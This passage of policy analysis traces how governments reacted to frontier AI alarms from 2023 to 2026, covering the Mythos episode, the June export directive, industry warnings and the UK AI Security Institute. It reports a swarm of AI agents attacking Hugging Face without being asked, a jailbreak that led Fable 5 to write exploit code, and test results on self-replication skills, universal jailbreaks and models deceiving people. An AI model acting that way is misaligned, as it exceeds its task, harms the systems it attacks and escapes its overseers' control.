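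Congress became involved more slowly. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on Mythos in May (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked for a plan to handle the many newly discovered flaws, more than 99% of which still had no fix when Anthropic announced the model (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They also asked for trusted defenders to have wider access to such tools.

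The signatories used a hacking scare to raise other subjects, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts. They asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in what frontier models can do, with thresholds for models that can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or help develop their own successors. They cited existing proposals for two of their requests, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had published in August 2025, eight months before Mythos.

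The executive order took eight weeks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent, the order's most senior champion, complained in private about the slow pace. It also described a turf clash in which he thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Officials disagreed about substance too, with economic and technology advisers worried about anything that might complicate the release of new models and security officials worried about a major attack. Trump cancelled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS. He signed a later version, reportedly with a shorter testing period, on 2 June without a ceremony.

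In The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
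4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

Developers can decline to take part, and Trump expressly said the order does not authorize compulsory licensing. But the threshold gives government officials a yes-or-no signal instead of a gradual one, and once the test exists, they no longer have to wait for a company to announce that something has changed.

The order's contents reflect who had championed it. The Treasury, which is not an obvious home for AI policy, leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws and shares responsibility for the testing scheme. The threshold covers only hacking, and leaves out the biological risks and AI-built successors that the 35 members of Congress had raised three weeks earlier. The alarm over Mythos therefore led the government to address only one part of frontier AI safety.

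### The export directive of 12 June

The administration used compulsion ten days after signing a voluntary scheme. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its next model, Mythos 5 to selected partners only and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, to the public. It described Fable 5 as more capable than anything it had made generally available before.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

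Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a power in a 2018 law that one expert said the department had never used. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access.

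The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

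This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials may have known things they did not share. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

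If Anthropic's account is roughly right, older models already gave anyone the ability that alarmed the government in June. This case differed because it involved a relative of Mythos, which had frightened officials in April. A more charitable reading is that officials acted because a narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a broader one, and because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the most capable model available for hacking. The quarrel over the Pentagon contract may also have made officials more willing to act against Anthropic, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners later in June at the government's request.

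The restrictions lasted 18 days. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked why the administration had imposed the restrictions and whether rival companies should expect the same. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

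Government attention to the risks of AI stayed high despite the withdrawal. On the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the episode as volatile and argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. A government that responds to thresholds will probably be somewhat volatile. Without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, officials could treat the same finding as an emergency or as a minor problem, and in June they did one and then the other.

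### Capability, banks or the decision to withhold

The announcement of 7 April combined a new capability, an obvious threat to banks and national security, and a company's refusal to sell its own product. Any of these might have caused the reaction, and because they came together, the Mythos case alone cannot show how much each one mattered. Comparing it with other episodes helps a little.

The capability was real, and even people with no interest in promoting Anthropic accepted this. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of the company, asked whether the warning was another of its scare tactics but concluded that this one was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Britain's AISI tested the model and also found it a step up in capability.

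But AISI said earlier models were already improving rapidly, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, denied that Mythos was a "special model" because he expected other companies to have similar ones within months. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. GPT-5.5 does not seem to have set off emergency meetings, even though OpenAI made it widely available. If capability alone determined attention, GPT-5.5 should have caused at least as much concern as Mythos. The comparison is imperfect, because officials were already on alert by then and the second model to reach a threshold is less newsworthy than the first.

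A link to national security was not enough either. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI to run an espionage campaign with little human involvement. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst sent the National Cyber Director questions about it in a letter from the Office of Sen. Hassan. The response from the top of government seems to have been much smaller than the response to Mythos, even though the campaign was an actual attack and Mythos had harmed nobody when Bessent called in the banks.

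The banks probably account for much of the difference. Financial regulators already regarded a cyberattack as one of the biggest risks to the financial system, and had for years required banks to hold capital against it. They also had the authority to summon chief executives at short notice. None of the examples Anthropic published specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank, for instance. Bessent and his counterparts abroad mostly made the connection to banks themselves. In June the head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, was still warning that models like Mythos could be used to destroy the financial system (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

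Anthropic's decision to withhold the model made the warning more credible, because companies often describe their products as powerful but rarely refuse to sell them. Some industry experts still suspected a marketing ploy, and a restricted release does create demand. Agencies, banks and allied governments all asked for access, and each request brought the model to the attention of another senior person. Withholding the model also gave officials something to take credit for. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "figured everything out", whereas Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own plan.

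Anthropic's decision to restrict the model explains the first response less well, because Vance and Bessent were questioning company heads a week before that decision became public, although Anthropic may have told them privately. Most plausibly, the model's capability gave officials a real reason to worry, the threat to banks brought in a powerful sponsor who could act within hours, and the restricted release kept attention on the subject for weeks. A model with the same skills and an ordinary launch would probably still have worried the security agencies, but it probably would not have dominated the IMF meetings.

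The mathematical results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 could be a better test of whether capability alone moves governments, because they were leaps in capability that threatened no bank and that no company had declared too dangerous to release. If capability alone is enough, the results should have led to meetings like the ones in April. If officials respond only to what they already fear or want, the results should have interested science ministries at most. It is not yet clear whether they moved any government. Even a strong response would be hard to interpret, because by late September the US executive branch was already calling all AI "super intelligence", and officials who think of AI that way may no longer need much explanation of what a new capability threatens or promises before they respond to it.

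## Public warnings by researchers and company heads

When startling models appeared in 2023 and 2026, people who build such systems issued public warnings. Officials can rarely check these warnings themselves because the people issuing them know far more about the models than anyone in government. Heads of government responded within days in 2023 and in September 2026, but a warning in October 2025 drew a much weaker response. Those who issued the warnings have had much more success getting attention than getting what they asked for.

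### Spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many people working on AI. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

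On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

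European politicians were among the first to respond to the pause letter. On 17 April, 26 days after it appeared, twelve members of the European Parliament called on the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a global summit. They disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted that powerful AI needed political attention. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May. That was three days after Hinton's announcement, so the White House had probably already planned the meeting.

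British policy shifted furthest. A week after the pause letter, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and stressed innovation. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. When the extinction statement appeared six days later, Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced the summit later held at Bletchley. In September von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

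This order of events weakens the case that the extinction statement caused the summit. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with three company heads in person, and governments don't usually plan an international summit in eight days. More plausibly, the statement gave a leader who was already interested a respectable public reason to act. It also included no specific demand, so a politician could agree with it without slowing down any company. Governments had taken up the subject of the pause letter but ignored its demand for a pause, which would have slowed companies down.

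### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute issued another public statement in October 2025, after governments had shifted their attention to economic growth. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which described them as a bipartisan coalition. The heads of the leading AI companies had not signed.

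Britain is a reasonable place to look for an effect of such warnings, because the governing Labour Party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a signatory of an open letter calling for a ban complained that more than a year had passed without a bill, and attributed the delay to competing priorities. In December, over 100 parliamentarians asked for stricter rules in a campaign organised by the pressure group Control AI. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the science ministry said AI was already regulated. At about the same time, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, warned that humanity might have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said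 that week that she was especially worried about teenagers using chatbots.

The warnings of late 2025 therefore reached many legislators but, as far as the British record shows, did not change what ministers were working on. Interest was also limited in Washington, where the January 2026 survey described earlier found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, the 2025 statement lacked the support of company heads and did not come soon after politicians had tried a model for themselves. It also asked for much more. Any of these differences could explain the weak response, as could the Trump administration's hostility to the subject.

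### September 2026

The next warnings came from inside the companies. In July 2026 Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that industry and government might need the option of gaining time to deal with emerging risks, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. In early September Altman told G20 officials at a meeting in North Carolina that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

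On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though he did not say the work was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and suggested agreements between laboratories or a temporary ban on some kinds of advance.

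Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate cannot be verified, but it was unusual for a senior employee to say such things while his employer was preparing to sell shares. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who already favoured regulation, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

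On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

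1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can inspect how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

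Amodei also explained why he now wanted something like a pause, which he thought had made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about such behaviour from them. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company, which kept building models in the meantime.

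Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day, and Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also signaled support. Altman promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk's support was weaker than the headlines implied. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

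Politicians responded faster than they had in 2023. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump's adviser David Sacks all commented on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, and China's foreign ministry commented on the 14th. Several of these comments were replies to reporters' questions about the warnings, which suggests that the press played a large part in bringing the warnings to leaders' attention. Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said he expected officials responsible for cyber and technology policy to meet that week to discuss what to do next, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

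It is hard to say how much of this attention the warnings produced, because the Hugging Face attack was still recent, midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Trump was already due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September. Amodei might have drawn much less attention in another month.

### An experiment on what legislators notice

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that avoids this difficulty by randomising what legislators received. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

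Each office received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions two of the emails' subjects: growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators in December 2021.

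Schiff and Schiff defined engagement as clicking a link to the story, fact sheet or other material, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, for example, 64 would have engaged with expert information and 67 with a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two methods as equally effective. Ethical and economic frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

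Offices in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more. The legislators who most need information may therefore work where there is the least capacity to absorb it.

A click is a very weak form of government attention. It takes a few seconds, a staff member may do it, and it doesn't commit the legislator to anything. For a law to pass, someone has to draft a bill, a committee has to hear it, and a majority has to vote for it, usually against organised opposition. A legislator may even open an email about regulation to prepare to fight that regulation. Schiff and Schiff measured the beginning of this process, so their percentages don't measure how likely a law becomes.

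Applying the results to warnings of extinction also takes some guesswork. The sender was a non-partisan think tank rather than a company with a financial interest, and it sent the emails a year before ChatGPT was released. The emails described a rivalry and a wrongful arrest, which are easier to picture than human extinction. Party affiliation may also matter more now. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois because they suspected that the early agreement between the parties might not last.

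Still, the experiment suggests one possible explanation for the order of events in September. Coxon had a better story, though the people who signed the July statement had far more authority. In the experiment's terms, a young researcher quitting his job is a narrative, while a carefully worded joint statement is closer to expert information. However, the experiment found no real difference between the two among legislators, so a story may help mainly in reaching the public and the press.

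### Objections to the warnings

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that it drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. The worry has some basis, since leaders can deal with only a few subjects at once, but the available evidence gives it little support. In the Swedish newspapers that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, articles about short-term risks increased more noticeably after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones. Kendall's concern about teenagers also came during a campaign about superintelligence. Alarm about extinction may move AI far enough up the agenda that other risks get more attention too. Neither example shows what would have happened without the warnings, so the objection could still be right in particular cases.

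Some have questioned the motives behind these warnings. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, because a product that could end the world must be a powerful one. In 2026, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use rules to keep newer rivals out. He also said that these companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

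*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most careful version of the case. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and would already be following the practices it wanted governments to impose on them. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He thinks the embedded evaluators would either be paid by people invested in Anthropic or earn much less than the staff beside them and soon apply for jobs at the company. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it.

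Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators have little power over a company that can send them away. But Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed voluntary standards alongside legislation because passing laws takes time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

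Marketing is also a poor explanation for the behavior of some of the people involved. Hinton had left Google, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Coxon also said that executives often sounded calmer in the press than in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Executives who were hyping the risks would sound more alarmed in public, though outsiders have only his word for the difference. Altman told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Some of those who dismissed the warnings had interests of their own. Jensen Huang, who called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

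Repeated warnings could also become less effective. The signatories of the pause letter wanted development to stop at GPT-4, but companies went far beyond it and the catastrophe they feared has not happened. Downs's theory of fading attention would predict a smaller response to each warning. The weak reaction in 2025 fits this prediction, but the reaction in 2026 does not. By then the models were much more capable and had broken into real computer systems, so those giving warnings could point to real incidents as well as arguments. If no swarm comes close to taking over the internet by September 2027, the date in Amodei's forecast, officials who doubted him will have a good reason to discount the next warning, even if the danger is only delayed.

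### Why the same warning drew opposite reactions

Trump rejected the call to slow down almost at once. He said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told Huang in a live phone call at a conference that the danger was a hoax. Johnson said the United States would lose to China if Congress rushed to regulate, and he wanted companies to lead on safety. Sacks told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without waiting for permission.

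Trump rejected Amodei's essay on the grounds that a slowdown would help China, but Chinese officials were just as hostile to it because they thought it would hold China back. Amodei had called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

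Britain's housing secretary, Angela Rayner, said she was pleased that the companies were talking about threats as well as opportunities, and pointed to AISI as evidence that the country was prepared. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accepted that AI was moving extraordinarily fast but said that governments could not keep up and "can't pass laws against mathematics", according to LBC's *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a fearful industry facing fearless governments. This description fits the public statements of Trump and the *Global Times*, but it fits Britain poorly and is too simple for China, which updated its own AI safety framework on 14 September.

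These leaders were responding to the same text, so the evidence in it can't explain why they reacted differently. Much of the difference comes from what each had already committed to. Trump had spent twenty months promising to win the AI race, and agreeing with Amodei would have meant slowing down while ahead. Rayner could agree without giving anything up, because Britain already had a testing institute and had no leading AI laboratory as large as OpenAI or Anthropic to restrain. Sunak's position in 2023 had been easier still, because the warning he received made no demands and he could welcome it by hosting a summit.

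Distrust of the people giving the warnings probably mattered less. Anthropic's months-long fight with the Pentagon gave the administration a reason to dismiss Amodei in particular, but Trump dismissed the warnings after Altman and Musk, who were not part of that fight, had endorsed them.

Trump was angry, but he paid attention to the subject. He returned to it repeatedly within two days, planned to summon AI executives, and conceded that there could be guardrails. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House's later accord with AI companies encouraged steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. This suggests that Trump objected mainly to slowing down and to compulsion, and that he could accept some of the plan once it was presented as his own. Congress did less. The House went into recess on 17 September, five days after Amodei's September essay, and was not due back until after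 the elections.

The strongest statement from a head of government came later, from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point and that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Amodei had said much the same eleven weeks earlier. But Burnham cited his own government's institute, AISI, which has no shares to sell to investors, for the claim that AI's abilities could outrun human control of it.

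## Advice from governments' own AI testing institutes

AISI, which Burnham cited in November 2026, was created in response to the alarm of 2023, which suggests a feedback loop. A burst of government attention creates an institute, which spends years gathering evidence about AI models. That evidence helps to start or justify the next burst, which leaves the institute with more money or a larger role. Britain has completed this loop once, though AISI probably did less to cause the second burst than the order of events suggests.

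AISI grew out of Sunak's meeting with the three company heads in May 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". He first set up a temporary team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. After 18 weeks, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations and described itself as a start-up inside government. Sunak announced the permanent institute at Bletchley that November. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

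A research institute also suited a government that did not want to regulate AI. By 2022 ministers had decided not to regulate the technology itself directly, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. AISI let Sunak respond to the alarm without abandoning that policy.

### What AISI can test, and who hears the results

AISI tests frontier models, often before their release, for abilities such as hacking and for weaknesses in their safeguards. It has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, so it depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that only legislation could guarantee access.

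In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but its access problems had started earlier. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1, though he said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

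American security concerns had therefore interrupted the supply of evidence to the British government, and the interruption drew more attention to AISI in Westminster. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month, Burnham used a trip to the United Nations to propose a leading role for AISI in global AI safety, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported.

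AISI can get its results to ministers quickly. The institute sits inside the science and technology department, and in May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Members of Parliament wait longer. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week.

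### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and tied it more closely to the security services and the military. In its announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the national security community. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised a partnership between the AI Security Institute and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took this as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier models in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

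Other critics thought the new name left too much out. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported complaints that "safety" covers more concerns, along with a joke from the technology site The Register that Britons could enjoy biased AI as long as they did not use it for terrorism. The objection is fair because the government's work on AI safety originally covered bias. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak listed bias and misinformation among the risks the government had analysed, alongside misuse and loss of control.

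Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit. He told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this possibility. The justification for the institute changed most. Kyle had recently launched a plan to make Britain a centre of AI innovation, and in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) he said none of the promised prosperity was possible unless the government could mitigate AI's risks. An institute that protects the country and reassures potential users of AI is easier to defend within a government focused on growth than one whose name suggests caution, so the new name may well have helped the work survive.

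The US government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025 without replacing it with "security", but the institute's supporters in Congress wanted it to do security work. In May, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China had asked Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to widen its role. They wanted it to test the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones and help companies prevent theft of their technology, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*. Like the founders of AISI, they wanted to avoid being surprised, in their case by China.

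### Advice shared by many states

Kyle's letter drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The review also originated at the Bletchley summit. Sunak argued in his speech there, published by the UK government, that countries' shared understanding had to keep pace with the technology. About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025.

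A report with this many sponsors gives a minister something to cite that does not come from a company or a single government. Kyle cited it to explain why a security institute should still study models that might escape human control. But a large group of experts needs months to agree on a text, so they cannot tell a minister about a model that came out last week. No official in a national government is responsible for acting on their conclusions. The first edition appeared just before the turn to growth, and there is little sign that the report slowed it.

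### An institute without an audience

Expertise inside government does not seem to be enough to keep leaders concerned about frontier AI. Britain's AISI was open throughout 2025 and had far better evidence than in 2023. Yet when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory powers, the minister Baroness Lloyd answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

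In December AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* picked out some alarming results:

- With an AI model, people without expert training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.
- Models' success rate in tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI thought they would probably still fail in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.
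- AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safeguards, for every system it tested.

Ministers presented the same report much more cheerfully. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* led with the improvement in safeguards. Testers had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next. The department left self-replication out of its headline findings and said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Making no recommendations probably helps AISI keep the trust of companies and ministers, but it also leaves others to say what the government should do about frightening findings.

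AISI reported in December that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold if it doubled every eight months and more than fivefold if it doubled every five. Yet ministers did not write to business leaders about AI cyberattacks until April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos.

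AISI did make a difference in April, when it could test Mythos for itself and most European regulators could not. Computing reported the results in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI cautioned that it had worked in controlled conditions and given the model explicit instructions and access. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses in *AI cyber threats* that AI models could increasingly do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. Without AISI, ministers would have had to rely on a company's claims about these capabilities or wait.

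The events of 2025 are therefore evidence against the idea that in-house expertise keeps leaders interested. Specialists kept working on frontier AI while ministers focused on other things, much as the theory of parallel and serial processing predicts. When a company's announcement brought ministers back to the subject, their own testers were ready. British ministers might have given frontier AI even less attention in 2025 without AISI, but they gave it so little that the difference cannot have been large.

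### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July, and by the autumn he had his own reasons to listen. He later told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office. His first arrangements for AI focused mostly on its potential benefits. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described a new taskforce that would use AI to boost growth and strengthen public services.

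The events at the end of November took three days:

1. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman in the following days.
2. On Sunday, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, set out the growing risks.
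3. On Monday, Burnham quoted their conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The government published the letter the same afternoon, at his request.
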